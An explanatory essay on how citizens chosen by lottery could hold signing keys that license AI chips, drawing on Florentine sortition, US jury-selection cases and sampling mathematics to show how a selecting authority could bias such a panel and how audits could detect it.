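# Who Runs the Lottery When Citizens Are Chosen as AI Compute Keyholders

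## Citizen keyholders and the body that selects them

A citizen keyholder is a member of the public, chosen by lottery, whose cryptographic signature counts towards permission to run a large AI computation. The idea combines two bodies of work that have developed mostly separately. AI governance researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless outside parties keep approving their use, with the approval split among several signers so that no single one controls the machines. Political theorists and democratic reformers have revived sortition, the practice of filling public roles by lottery, which courts still use for juries and governments now use for citizens' assemblies.

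No compute scheme is known to use citizen keyholders. Anyone who set one up would need someone to run the lottery, which involves obtaining a list of people, inviting them, deciding the mix of people in the group, drawing the names, replacing those who drop out and recording who holds which cryptographic key. The person or body that does any of these tasks is the selecting authority. It formally holds no key, but whether it can still decide which computations run depends on how much freedom it has at each step and who can check what it did.

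### Chips that stop without a licence

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) defines compute as the aggregate processing power used to train AI models. Compute appeals to regulators because it is physical, unlike data and algorithms, which can be copied freely. Large training runs need buildings full of chips that draw a great deal of power, governments can withhold the chips, and anyone with access to the machines can count the operations. The supply chain is also narrow. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect little else.

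The relevant rule is a licence that the chip itself checks using digital signatures, which work with a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple design that builds on earlier proposals for "offline licensing". A licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains the device number of the chip it is for, a licence number, and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work). When the chip starts up or its allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for a licence and checks that the device number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has already used, and that the signature matches the regulator's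 public key. If all three checks pass, the chip adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for the next licence. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, or roughly six to eight days of running at 1.5 to 2 gigahertz.

Petrie thought that engineers could build a proof of concept in about three months and a more robust version in six, because the design needs only new firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip). That design is vulnerable to physical tampering, so Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) moves the check into the circuits. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, each controlling an operation the chip needs to work. Each block sends a new random number to whoever authorises use and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so old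 licences don't work. The allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

Both designs are dead man's switches: a chip stops unless it receives a new licence. A keyholder who is ill, unreachable or has lost a device therefore has the same effect on the chips as one who refuses to sign.

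None of this hardware exists in the form that governance would need. Ansari says embedded off-switches require research and development, and reports an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop this general kind of on-chip metering and licensing. The estimate adds four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. Petrie's shorter timetable is for the firmware version, which gives up protection against physical attack in order to be ready sooner.

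### Splitting the power to sign

Whoever holds the private key in such a scheme decides which chips run. Petrie treats this first as a problem of theft, since a thief with the key could issue unlimited licences. The 2024 design suggests that several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two thirds, should sign each licence. The 2025 design recommends a quorum of independent parties for the same reason.

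There is also a political reason. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a few executives or officials with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power, even in an established democracy, and recommends that developers share capabilities with several independent stakeholders. Forethought does not propose citizen keyholders, but if the danger is a small group acting alone, requiring many keyholders to act together is an obvious safeguard.

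The cryptographic tool for this is threshold signing, which requires at least *t* of the *n* keyholders to sign. In one version, each keyholder has a separate key, and the chip, or a computer between the keyholders and the chip, counts valid signatures until it reaches *t*. In another, there is a single public key, and the matching private key exists only as *n* shares, any *t* of which can together produce one signature. Either way, fewer than *t* keyholders cannot unlock anything, and any *n* − *t* + 1 can block everything by refusing to sign, because only *t* − 1 remain. Raising the threshold therefore makes a computation harder to approve and easier to block.

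The best-known public proposal of this sort requires every keyholder to sign. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested in *d/acc* (2025) that industrial AI hardware should carry a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. Any one of the bodies could therefore shut the hardware down by withholding its signature. The signatures would not name a device, so keeping one data centre running would mean keeping all of them running. Buterin counts this as an advantage because governments could not quietly exempt their own militaries. He presents the scheme as a reserve power, to be used if legal liability for AI harms proves too weak, that could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years.

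Other proposals have the signers approve particular computations. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects that regulators might in time pre-approve the largest training runs, much as they now do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. According to Ansari, Belfield also describes a version in which all parties must approve a run cryptographically before it begins. Sastry and colleagues describe much the same thing, and Petrie and co-authors propose operating licences that need the consent of all or most of a defined set of governments. Ansari groups these three proposals as "multiparty cryptographic control of training runs", compares them to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, and gives them the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative". No prototype exists, and the open questions include how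 to manage the keys, what happens when a signer does not respond, how much delay the approvals would add, and how to choose the signers.

That last question gets very little attention in this literature. Petrie's 2024 design does not specify the regulating organisations, beyond the advice that they should probably not be chip makers, which have a conflict of interest. The 2025 design puts authorisation decisions out of scope. Buterin does not say who would pick the three international bodies. The omission is forgivable when the signers are regulators or governments, which already exist and have their own ways of appointing people, but a panel of citizens has to be assembled by somebody.

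### Why choose keyholders by lot

The case for a lottery rests largely on what it excludes from the choice. In *The Political Potential of Sortition* (2008), the political theorist Oliver Dowlen calls the draw a "blind break", a point in the procedure where nobody's judgement, loyalty or interest affects the result. Peter Stone makes a similar argument in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011). Because a lottery selects among candidates without using reasons, improper reasons such as party, kinship or money cannot sway it. Good reasons, such as competence, are excluded too, so a lottery makes most sense where keeping out the bad reasons matters more to people than keeping the good ones.

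Keyholding for AI looks like a plausible case for a lottery. Capturing the signers would be enormously valuable, and their decision is mostly a yes or a no, though deciding on a frontier training run may take considerable technical understanding. A lottery also makes bribery harder, because someone who wants to corrupt a citizen panel has to wait for the names or bribe a large part of the population, whereas they would know years ahead which appointed regulator to cultivate.

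But the argument covers only the draw itself. Once the names are known, a briber has a short list of ordinary people to target, most of them with fewer defences than a regulator has. And before the draw, every choice that a person makes about who goes into it brings reasons, proper or improper, back into the selection, and the blind break does not protect against the people making those choices. In republican Florence, for example, officials vetted the names before they went into the bags.

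### Proposals to give citizens authority over AI

The most concrete recent proposal concerns the values of AI models rather than chips. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing. The Council would choose three "constitutions" from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who gather at least 100,000 signatures. AI companies use such documents to set the values and rules their models follow. Companies could ignore the Council's choices, but some federal contracts would require a model trained on one of the three constitutions.

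In Frazier's plan, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would help compile and vet the briefing material, analyse the candidate constitutions, test models trained under them, and call the Council back if a constitution became inadequate. He says explicitly that CAISI would not select constitutions. He does not say who would select the Council, though this is no great fault in a plan he offers as a sketch to start a conversation. His essay calls the members both "randomly selected" and "representative", but a plain lottery for 100 seats would sometimes produce a group that looks little like the country, and many people invited would decline. Whoever selects the Council would have to decide which characteristics count as representative and adjust the draw to fit.

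Antoine Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes a larger system, in which parallel citizen juries oversee artificial general intelligence. Separate juries would handle safety review, economic transition, rights and justice, and global commons, and a "meta-jury" would settle conflicts among them. An open ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert brief. Vergne writes that random selection "shields against capture", which is also Dowlen and Stone's argument, but he does not say who would do the selecting. He does not list the draw among the ledger's records, though it would be one of the easiest to add.

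The political theorist Hélène Landemore's proposal comes closest to giving citizens the power that a compute keyholder would have. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues that a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments could slow the development of dangerous AI. Independence from governments is difficult as soon as organizers start inviting people, because most of the registers they could use belong to governments.

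The parts of the citizen-keyholder idea have been published separately, at different levels of detail. Licences that a chip checks have worked designs. Split signing has been proposed as a concept, with regulators, governments or international bodies as the signers. Other proposals give randomly chosen citizens authority over AI, which they exercise by deliberating and voting. None of the work above combines these proposals by giving a cryptographic key to a citizen drawn by lot.

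The combination raises the practical question of how often the citizens would sign, which neither side has had to answer. Under Buterin's weekly rhythm, a two-year term would mean 104 rounds, and the world's AI hardware would shut down if too few people took part in any one of them. Approving individual training runs would take much less work. In 2024, Belfield put the number of companies that matter at five to ten, each able to carry out one or two frontier runs a year, which would mean five to twenty decisions annually. That is closer to a jury's workload and leaves time to hear evidence.

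### From source list to registered key

Whatever the citizens sign, somebody has to turn a population into a set of working keys. The steps run roughly as follows.

1. The selecting authority obtains a source list, the register of people from which it draws invitations. An electoral roll is a typical example.
2. It invites some of the people on the list. Those who agree to serve form the pool.
3. Someone sets quotas. A quota is a minimum and maximum number of seats for people with a given characteristic, for instance at least seven and at most eight women on a panel of 15.
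4. Someone chooses a selection algorithm, the procedure that draws a panel meeting the quotas from the pool. The algorithm and the quotas together fix each pool member's selection probability, the chance of ending up on the panel, and that chance need not be the same for everyone.
5. The authority feeds a random number, the seed, into the algorithm. With the pool, quotas and algorithm fixed, the seed determines the panel.
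6. People leave, and alternates, whom the authority selected in advance, take their seats. If the authority runs the selection again after a first result exists, that is a redraw.
7. Key registration records which cryptographic key belongs to which selected person. From then on the system responds to keys and has no knowledge of people.

One office can perform all seven steps, or several can divide them. Citizens' assemblies go through roughly the first six, and they provide most of the evidence on how an organiser can bias a lottery. That evidence needs some care when applied to keyholders, because a government can question or ignore a skewed assembly's report, whereas the chips start as soon as a skewed panel of keyholders unlocks a computation. The seventh step, key registration, has no real counterpart in assemblies, so evidence on it has to come from elsewhere.

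### Fifteen citizens, ten signatures

For example, suppose a panel has 15 citizens, and at least 10 must sign to unlock a computation. Suppose also that 30% of the population are compliant, meaning that they would sign whatever the selecting authority wants signed, whether from loyalty, deference, fear or payment. To unlock a computation that nobody else would approve, the authority needs at least 10 compliant members on the panel.

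If the draw is honest and the population large, each seat goes to a compliant person with probability *p* = 0.3, independently of the others. The number of compliant members, *X*, then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X \ge 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{15} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.3^{k}\, 0.7^{15-k} \approx 0.0037$$

Each term is the number of ways to choose which *k* seats are compliant, times the probability of that pattern. Panels with exactly 10 compliant members contribute 0.30 percentage points, those with exactly 11 contribute 0.06, and the rest is negligible. The total is about 0.4%, or roughly one in 270 honest draws. The average panel has 4.5 compliant members.

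Blocking a request is far easier, since six refusals leave only nine possible signers, which is too few. If the same 30% would refuse when the authority asked, an honest draw would put at least six of them on the panel about 28% of the time. The table gives both chances for other shares of the population.

| Share of population compliant | Chance of 10 or more (can unlock alone) | Chance of 6 or more (can block alone) |
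|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.01% | 6% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 28% |
| 40% | 3.4% | 60% |
| 50% | 15% | 85% |
| 60% | 40% | 97% |

Raising the threshold makes accidental capture less likely but blocking easier. If 12 of 15 signatures are required and 30% of the population is still compliant, the chance of accidental capture falls to about 0.009%, and four refusals are enough to block.

The 0.4% is a baseline for a hard case, and it depends on two simplifications. The first is that the other 70% always refuse, which is realistic for an outrageous request but for few others. If half of them would have signed on the merits anyway, each member signs with probability 0.65, and the request passes about 56% of the time without any manipulation. The second is that the panel comes from the whole population. In practice it comes from people who accepted an invitation, and the compliant share among them may well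 be different.

An honest lottery produces a body that would pass the outrageous request in one draw in 270. An authority that doesn't want to wait for that draw has to find five or six more compliant members than an honest lottery gives it on average.

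## The list of names and the invitations

Because a lottery can pick only people who are in it, an authority that needs five or six extra compliant members can leave the draw alone and manipulate the source list, the eligibility rules and the letters of invitation. Onlookers would still see an honest draw. Florence under the Medici family came close to this for about sixty years, and enough records survive for economists to have measured the effect.

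### How Florence filled its bags

From 1328, Florence chose its government by lot. The three highest offices had 37 seats in total, with terms of two to four months, so the city had to fill about 150 positions each year. The most important were the eight priors and the Standard-bearer of Justice, who together formed the Signoria.

Belloc, Drago and colleagues describe the procedure in *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (2022). Neighbourhoods and guilds put forward lists of citizens. In a step called the scrutiny, a commission voted on each name and admitted those who won a majority. Slips with the approved names went into separate bags for different offices, guild groups and neighbourhoods. When a term ended, a notary drew names in front of the sitting government. He checked that each man was alive, in the city, old enough, free of tax debts and not recently out of office. If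 a man failed any of these checks, the notary drew again.

The commission consisted of the 37 men then in office and 80 prominent citizens they had picked. The people in power therefore decided who could succeed them, and a random draw determined which of the approved men served and when.

According to Brown University Library's *Brief Historical Overview*, which accompanies a database of Florentine office-holders, the bags were kept under lock and key in the sacristy of Santa Croce. The notary drew from them only after officials had carried the chest holding them to the government palace and opened it before witnesses. These precautions protected the slips from tampering after the scrutiny but could not prevent manipulation of the scrutiny itself. The city was supposed to hold a scrutiny about every five years, but a ruling group that liked the names already in the bags could gain by delaying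 it.

The *accoppiatori*, the officials who filled the bags, allowed more direct control. Florence used them to preselect candidates in some draws as early as the 1340s. From about 1387, half of the priors allotted to the major guilds came from a special bag, the *Borsellino* or "little purse", which held the names of men the ruling group thought loyal. The registers contain evidence of the preselection. Notaries drew fewer names from the little purse than from the general bag before they found someone who could take office, because there was little point in preselecting men who would fail the checks.

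The draw could still hurt the people in charge. In September 1433 a government that included men close to the rival Albizzi family banished Cosimo de' Medici, the banker who led the Medici. A year later the draw produced a government that included several of his friends. The new government called an assembly of citizens, which approved a special commission, and the commission recalled Cosimo and exiled the leader of the Albizzi. A new scrutiny and new bags of names followed.

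Under the Medici, the *accoppiatori* did much more than stock the little purse, though not every year. Florentines used the phrase *a mano* ("by hand") for offices that officials filled in effect by appointment. Rubinstein's *The government of Florence under the Medici (1434 to 1494)*, first published in 1966, examines these controls, which the family built up gradually. The Medici seldom held high office themselves and left the formal institutions as they were.

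### Capture with the draw still running

To measure what changed, Belloc and colleagues used the records of the three highest offices from 1393 to 1479. These cover 34,546 draws from 1,159 bags, 10,375 terms of office, and 5,857 men from 748 families. They matched these records with tax assessments of household wealth from 1427, 1457 and 1480, and with an existing list showing which leading families supported the Medici in 1426, which opposed them and which were split.

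For each surname *z* that held office in a given period, they estimated

$$\text{draws}_i = \alpha + \delta_z S_i^{z} + \xi_i$$

draws*ᵢ* is the number of times man *i*'s name was drawn from the bags, and *S* equals 1 if his surname is *z* and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *δ* is how many more times, on average, men of that family were drawn than everyone else. If family made no difference, *δ* would be close to zero for nearly every surname.

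At the 5% significance level, about 19 of the 387 families in the first period should look unusual by chance, so the number of unusual surnames in one period means little, and comparing periods is more informative. From 1393 to 1426, only four of the unusual surnames belonged to families with a known allegiance, and they show no political pattern. One Medici supporter and two opponents came up unusually often, and one supporter came up unusually seldom. From 1427 to 1456, many more surnames stand out, and every family of known allegiance that came up unusually often was on the Medici side. That was still true from 1457 to 1479, when every family of known allegiance that came up unusually seldom was an opponent.

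The test cannot show whether the bags or the draw were rigged, because how often a man is drawn depends on how many bags contain his name as well as on what the notary does. Other evidence points to the bags. The number of dead men whose names were drawn fell sharply under the Medici, because they ordered completely new bags, whereas earlier governments had often merged old ones with new. Belloc and colleagues also suspect the checks after the draw. From the late 1420s, more men lost their seats over tax debts. Better tax records explain much of that increase, but the team cannot rule out that officials sometimes used the rule against political enemies.

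The regime, if anything, spread seats more widely than before. Over the next thirty years, 145 families that had held none between 1393 and 1426 took about 20% of them. An inspector who checked only whether many different families were serving would have thought the system had improved. The newcomers were on average richer than the old office-holding families, and the Medici gained their support by letting them in.

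The earlier system was not especially democratic either. Two hundred families held 87% of the seats between 1393 and 1426. Witt (1976), in *Florentine politics and the ruling class, 1382-1407*, quotes Giovanni Cavalcanti's remark about the 1420s that "many were elected to office but few to the government", and adds that most modern historians accept this as a description of the whole period from 1382 to 1434. The lottery rotated offices within an elite, and some members of that elite had much more influence than others.

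Holding office seems to have become profitable after the Medici captured the draw. Before the Medici, each extra term was associated with a rise of about one percentile in a man's wealth ranking. Because the draw was then as good as random, Belloc and colleagues could use the number of times a man's name was drawn to isolate the effect of holding office, which was zero. The association was 2.85 percentiles for terms served between 1427 and 1456, and 4.54 for 1457 to 1479. The Republic also began to pay members of the Medici faction higher interest on their loans to the city. The team roughly estimates that the regime diverted between 2.75% and 10.6% of direct taxes. These later figures are less secure than the surname results. Only the first and last of the three wealth associations differ significantly from each other, and the manipulated draws no longer provided a natural experiment. The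 study is also a discussion paper, which its publisher describes as provisional.

The Florentine precedent applies only partly to keyholders. Florence's officials chose among a few thousand men, many of whom they knew, and nobody can vet a national electoral roll that way. But keyholders would control something valuable and technical, so there would be pressure to screen them for security risks or competence. If the selecting authority did the screening, it would be running a scrutiny in the Florentine sense.

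### Jurors chosen by commissioners

American courts have had to decide what counts as proof that someone has tampered with a list. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court examined the "key man" system that Texas used to select grand juries, which decide whether to charge a suspect. A judge appointed three to five jury commissioners, who picked 15 to 20 people from around the county. The judge then tested whether those people met the legal qualifications, which included "good moral character".

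Rodrigo Partida, whom a grand jury in Hidalgo County had indicted in 1972, argued that the commissioners passed over Mexican-Americans like him. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population. Over 11 years, the court had summoned 870 people for grand jury service, and 339 of them (39%) had Spanish surnames. A random draw would have produced about 688.

In his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling, Chief Justice Burger objected that the comparison should be with people eligible to serve. Jurors had to be literate in English, and 22.9% of the county's Spanish-surnamed residents over 25 had no schooling. The objection is sensible for any comparison with raw population figures. The majority answered by recalculating with only residents over 25 who had some schooling, 65% of whom were Spanish-surnamed. The gap between 65% and 39% was still far too large to be explained by chance.

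The majority ruled that the wide gap, combined with a procedure that left so much to the commissioners' discretion, was enough to presume deliberate discrimination unless Texas could explain the gap. Texas did not call the commissioners to testify, and it lost. Three of the five commissioners in Partida's case were Mexican-American, but the majority did not accept that as a rebuttal.

A lower court had suggested a less sinister explanation, that the commissioners came from the richer part of the county and tended to choose their peers. This would be nearly as bad for a keyholder panel, because an official who picks people he knows and respects will get a group that tends to agree with him, even if he never asks how they would vote.

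### Two cities missing from the list

In Connecticut, the jury list was flawed, though there was no sign that anyone intended it. The federal court in Hartford drew its jurors from the voter rolls of 84 towns. Its clerk collected a random tenth of each roll and sent the names to a computer centre at Yale University, where staff entered them into a database of about 68,000 people. About twice a year, a program drew names from the database, and the clerk sent those people questionnaires to find out who was qualified.

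In *United States v. Osorio*, a federal judge ruled on a challenge to the system and found that none of the 4,631 questionnaires had gone to Hartford or New Britain, the two largest cities in the area (Daly, 1992). The two cities had about a sixth of the area's population, 63% of its black residents of voting age and 68% of its Hispanic residents of voting age. New Britain's list had reached the clerk on paper, but nobody had entered it into the computer. Hartford's absence was harder to explain, because about 5,500 of its voters were in the database and the program had never picked one. The man who ran the database testified that this was chance. Daly put the odds of that happening by chance at less than one in 10^174.

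A research report for the Connecticut General Assembly (2020) explains that the error occurred because the computer read the "d" at the end of "Hartford" as "deceased". Time magazine reported that the "d" had slipped into a column meant for information about the jurors, so the system listed 5,500 healthy people as dead. It also reported that Hartford residents had not done their share of grand jury duty for three years.

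The government offered several defences that a selecting authority might also try. It argued that the defendant had suffered no harm, because his own group of 50 potential grand jurors had included two Hispanic people and one black person. Daly replied that the defendant had a right to a fair procedure, and that a lucky result did not make up for a flawed list. The government also argued that the written plan did not call for leaving out the two cities and that the error was mechanical. Daly held that this type of claim requires no proof of intent, and he dismissed the indictment.

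Correcting the list also caused problems. In *U.S. v. Jackman*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned a bank robbery conviction because the clerks' method of making up for the missing cities also failed to give a fair cross-section of the community. Such errors still happen. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2021) described one that dropped some voters in four counties because their mailing address differed from their voting address.

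Texas lost because the judges inferred that the skew was intended, but a court rejected Connecticut's list without inferring intent. Courts have disagreed about how different the two situations are. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Ricketts v. City of Hartford* (1996), a separate opinion attacked the majority for treating the Texas system as considered policy and the case before it as mere "mishaps and botches". Numbers alone rarely show whether a skew was intended, and an authority caught with a skewed list can always blame the software. The safer rule for keyholders is the one in *Osorio*, which is to discard a skewed list whatever the reason, because the panel would be equally skewed either way.

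### How to tell a skewed list from bad luck

Both cases used the same arithmetic, which is also that of the 15-seat example. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population and the authority draws *n* people at random, the expected number from the group is *np*, and the typical chance variation, the standard deviation, is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

A result more than two or three standard deviations from the expected number, *np*, is suspicious. In Texas, *n* was 870 and *p* was 0.791, so the expected number was 688, with a standard deviation of about 12. The observed number was 339, which is 29 standard deviations too low. The Supreme Court put the odds of that happening by chance at less than one in 10^140.

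In Connecticut, 1,687 of the returned questionnaires gave the person's race. Black residents were 6.34% of the voting-age population, so about 107 of those questionnaires should have come from them, with a standard deviation of 10, but only 52 did. That gap is enough to show that something was wrong, and a count by town showed where. If questionnaires had been sent in proportion to population, about 770 would have gone to the two missing cities. Comparing several characteristics helps because a fault that is hard to see in one can be obvious in another.

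The test needs large numbers, so it works badly on the panel itself. If a group makes up 30% of the population, a panel of 15 should contain 4.5 of its members on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so even eight members would be within two standard deviations. Among 20,000 invitations, the expected number is 6,000 and the standard deviation is only 65, so 6,200 would be three standard deviations above the expected number. Anyone trying to catch a biased authority should therefore test the list of people it invited, before any of them reply.

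### Invitations that go through town halls

Most citizens' assemblies start with letters to a random sample of the public, and the lists organisers can sample from vary by country. Gölz, Maly and colleagues (2025) note in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* that the Nordic countries have central population registers, which make an equal draw straightforward. Britain and the United States have none, so organisers there write to random households from postal lists. These lists under-represent rural areas, Hispanic households and households that do not speak English, among others. A draw of households also gives someone who lives alone a better chance than someone in a family of five, unless the organiser corrects for it.

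Germany's registers belong to its municipalities, of which there are more than 10,000, and an organiser has to ask each one for access. For a national assembly on nutrition, the organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters to no more than 80 municipalities while giving every resident the same chance of getting one. That takes two draws, one of municipalities and one of people within them. The rule that makes the chances equal is

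$$\Pr(\text{town chosen}) \times (\text{letters if chosen}) = 20{,}000 \times (\text{town's share of population})$$

Germany has about 84 million people, so a town of 8,400 should receive two letters on average. If every chosen town gets 250 letters, the organiser must choose this one with a probability of 2/250, or one in 125. A city of 840,000 should receive 200 letters on average, so it should be chosen in four draws out of five. Very small places complicate this because the smallest municipality has nine inhabitants, and many towns are reluctant to let an organiser sample more than about a tenth of their residents. The organisers also split the country into 42 groups by state and town size, and ran a separate draw in each.

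Until recently, organisers relaxed the limits on letters and municipalities because they had no method that met every condition. Gölz and colleagues provide several, some easier to check than others. One uses an optimisation program to bring each town's letters as close as possible to a target that grows with the town's size. It did so almost perfectly in 35 of the 42 groups, but the resulting probabilities have little visible structure and are hard to explain to the public. Another sorts towns of similar size into "buckets" and picks one from each with probability proportional to population. It matches the targets less closely, but every town knows in advance how many letters it will get if chosen, and a journalist with a spreadsheet could confirm that the chances are equal. For a draw that selects keyholders, being this easy to check would justify some loss of precision.

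All these methods give equal chances before the draw, but more than 99% of municipalities end up receiving no letters. A dishonest organiser can therefore tilt the invitations by choosing convenient towns instead of drawing them, even if every later step is random. The tilt is also harder to detect, because letters arrive in blocks and people in the same town resemble each other. Suppose a group's share varies between towns with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 80 equal blocks, its share of the letters would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, roughly five times what 20,000 independent letters would give. An honest draw can therefore look odd, and a dishonest organiser can blame chance for a rigged one. The remedy is to draw the towns in public, using probabilities published beforehand.

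The draw within each town also needs checking. Gölz and colleagues assume in their calculations that it is uniform, but if town officials pull the names themselves, up to 80 offices each do a small part of the selecting authority's job.

### Who answers the letter

People then decide whether to join the pool, but the organiser influences that decision through pay and the excuses it allows. Florence paid its highest officials little or nothing, which suited men with other income. The Connecticut court's questionnaire let members of whole professions ask to be excused, including lawyers, doctors, nurses, clergy and teachers. The same rule would leave a keyholder panel with fewer of the people best able to question a technical briefing.

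Persistence with people who are hard to reach also affects who ends up in the pool. In *United States v. Rioux* (1995), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut described how the clerk re-sent every juror questionnaire that the post office returned, using a new address if there was one, and kept a list by town of those that came back twice. An organiser who followed up only some of the missing replies could change the pool without changing the list of names.

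Small differences in acceptance rates have large effects on the pool of volunteers. In the earlier example, a panel of 15 with a threshold of 10 is drawn from a population in which 30% are compliant. If the authority sends letters to 20,000 people chosen completely at random, about 6,000 reach compliant people and 14,000 reach others. If 7% of the compliant accept and 3% of the rest do, each group supplies 420 volunteers and the pool is 50% compliant. If only 2% of the rest accept, they supply 280 and the pool is 60% compliant.

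| | Honest pool | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant people who accept | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| Others who accept | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Compliant share of the pool | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Average compliant members on the panel | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Chance of 10 or more | 0.4% | 15% | 40% |

Even with a fair lottery, a controlling panel is roughly 40 times as likely from pool A as from the honest pool, and 110 times as likely from pool B. The authority may not have to cheat to end up with a skewed pool, since people who trust an institution are plausibly more likely to answer its letters.

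Several mild biases, none of which would look dramatic alone, can together skew the pool as much as one large bias. If the authority sends its letters to towns where 40% of people are compliant, and compliant people accept one and a half times as often as others, the pool is again 50% compliant.

Deleting names from a large register is a much weaker method. Suppose a list lost a sixth of the population, as Connecticut's did, and every missing person would have refused to sign. The compliant share would rise only from 30% to 36%, and the chance of a controlling panel from 0.4% to about 1.5%. To reach 50%, the authority would have to remove 40% of the names, all of them belonging to people who would refuse. Florence's rulers got so much control because they started from an empty bag and decided whom to admit.

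### Checks on the list

The law should therefore start from a register that covers nearly everyone, and define eligibility by facts that some other body records. American federal courts do roughly this. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire explains that each court must have a written plan for selecting jurors, and that a defendant can win a challenge by showing a "substantial failure to comply" with the statute. In its plan, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut promises random selection from a fair cross-section of the community and forbids exclusion on grounds including race. Most of the qualifications in *Osorio* were facts such as age, citizenship and residence, which leave much less room for judgement than Texas's requirement of "good moral character".

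If keyholders need technical knowledge, the authority can teach them after the draw instead of testing them beforehand. Frazier's plan does this with a three-month briefing. Security checks are harder to postpone. A separate body could carry them out using published criteria, and it should have to report how many people it rejected and why, since a high rejection rate would itself be a warning.

The authority should also have to finalize the list before anyone knows the random number that will decide the draw. It can publish the names or, where privacy or the risk of bribery rules that out, a commitment to them. This prevents quiet additions and deletions later, but it does not prove that the list was complete. A commitment to Connecticut's database would have preserved the records that wrongly marked 5,500 voters as dead. The clerk there would have exposed both faults by publishing, for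 each town, how many names he received, how many went into the computer and how many questionnaires he posted. New Britain's total would have dropped to zero at the second count and Hartford's at the third.

Comparison with the population comes last, and its main weakness is that no census records whether people would obey the selecting authority. Belloc and colleagues could detect the Medici only because other scholars had already identified each family's faction. A modern auditor would need stand-ins for compliance, such as region, public employment or, where the state records it, party registration. A careful authority could try to select on something the auditor had not thought to measure.

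The auditor also needs access and time. In *Osorio* the lawyers needed the chief judge's permission to look at the questionnaires. Daly twice rejected their claim under the jury statute because they had missed a seven-day deadline, and the case survived only on constitutional grounds. By then Hartford had been missing from the jury list for about three years. A keyholder panel could unlock its first computation within weeks, so an outside auditor would have to check the invitations before the draw and have the power to stop the draw.

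## Quotas and who sets them

People who accept an invitation will differ from those who don't, even if the source list is complete and the invitations are fair. Climate Assembly UK, which six House of Commons committees commissioned in 2019, wrote to 30,000 households, and 1,748 people offered to take part. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* that pools like this tend to contain too many people from some groups, such as college graduates. If every volunteer has the same chance of selection, the panel will on average be as skewed as the pool. Organisers correct for this with quotas, so somebody has to decide the right mix of people.

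### From a skewed pool to a valid panel

*Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) gives the example of a 100-person assembly on climate change. Suppose 18% of the population is "not very concerned" about the subject, but only 5% of the volunteers are. An equal-chance draw from the volunteers would seat about five such people. The organiser can instead set a quota of between 16 and 20.

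In general, the organiser picks some characteristics, such as gender or age group, and lists the possible values of each. For every characteristic *f* and value *v* there is a lower bound *ℓ* and an upper bound *u*. If *n*(*S*) is the number of people on panel *S* with that value, the panel is valid when it has the right number of members and

$$\ell_{f,v} \le n_{f,v}(S) \le u_{f,v} \quad \text{for every } f \text{ and } v$$

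Quotas give volunteers in the pool unequal chances of selection. If the climate pool has 1,000 volunteers, 50 of them are "not very concerned". With 18 seats reserved for them, each has on average a 36% chance of selection, while the other 950 share 82 seats and have an 8.6% chance. This offsets an earlier difference, because unconcerned people were about a quarter as likely as others to volunteer. Across the whole population, the average person in either group is equally likely to end up on the panel. The quota can be defended as fair to the majority on this ground only if it matches the group's share of the population.

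### Three reserved seats

A quota can also give a group far more than its share. Suppose the rules reserve 3 of the 15 keyholder seats for people with security experience, because they may be better at spotting a deceptive request. If four of the 100 volunteers have that experience, each of them has a 75% chance of selection. The other 96 each have a 12.5% chance at the remaining 12 seats. Without the quota, everyone's chance would be 15%.

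There are about 2.5 × 10^17 ways to choose 15 people from 100, and this one quota rules out 99% of them. Because of the quota, anyone who has seen the pool also knows that three of the four will be keyholders, so a briber can secure three seats before the draw by paying all four.

The four might also share a background, such as a former employer in government. If all four are compliant, the selecting authority starts with three of the ten signatures it needs. If each of the other 12 seats goes to a compliant person with probability 0.3, the chance of a controlling panel is 3.9%, about ten times the 0.4% chance in an honest draw.

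Florence's "little purse" was a quota of this kind, based on loyalty to the ruling group. "Security experience" is a more respectable criterion, but someone still has to define it. A definition that includes retired intelligence officers but excludes people who find flaws in commercial software would greatly change who fills the four places.

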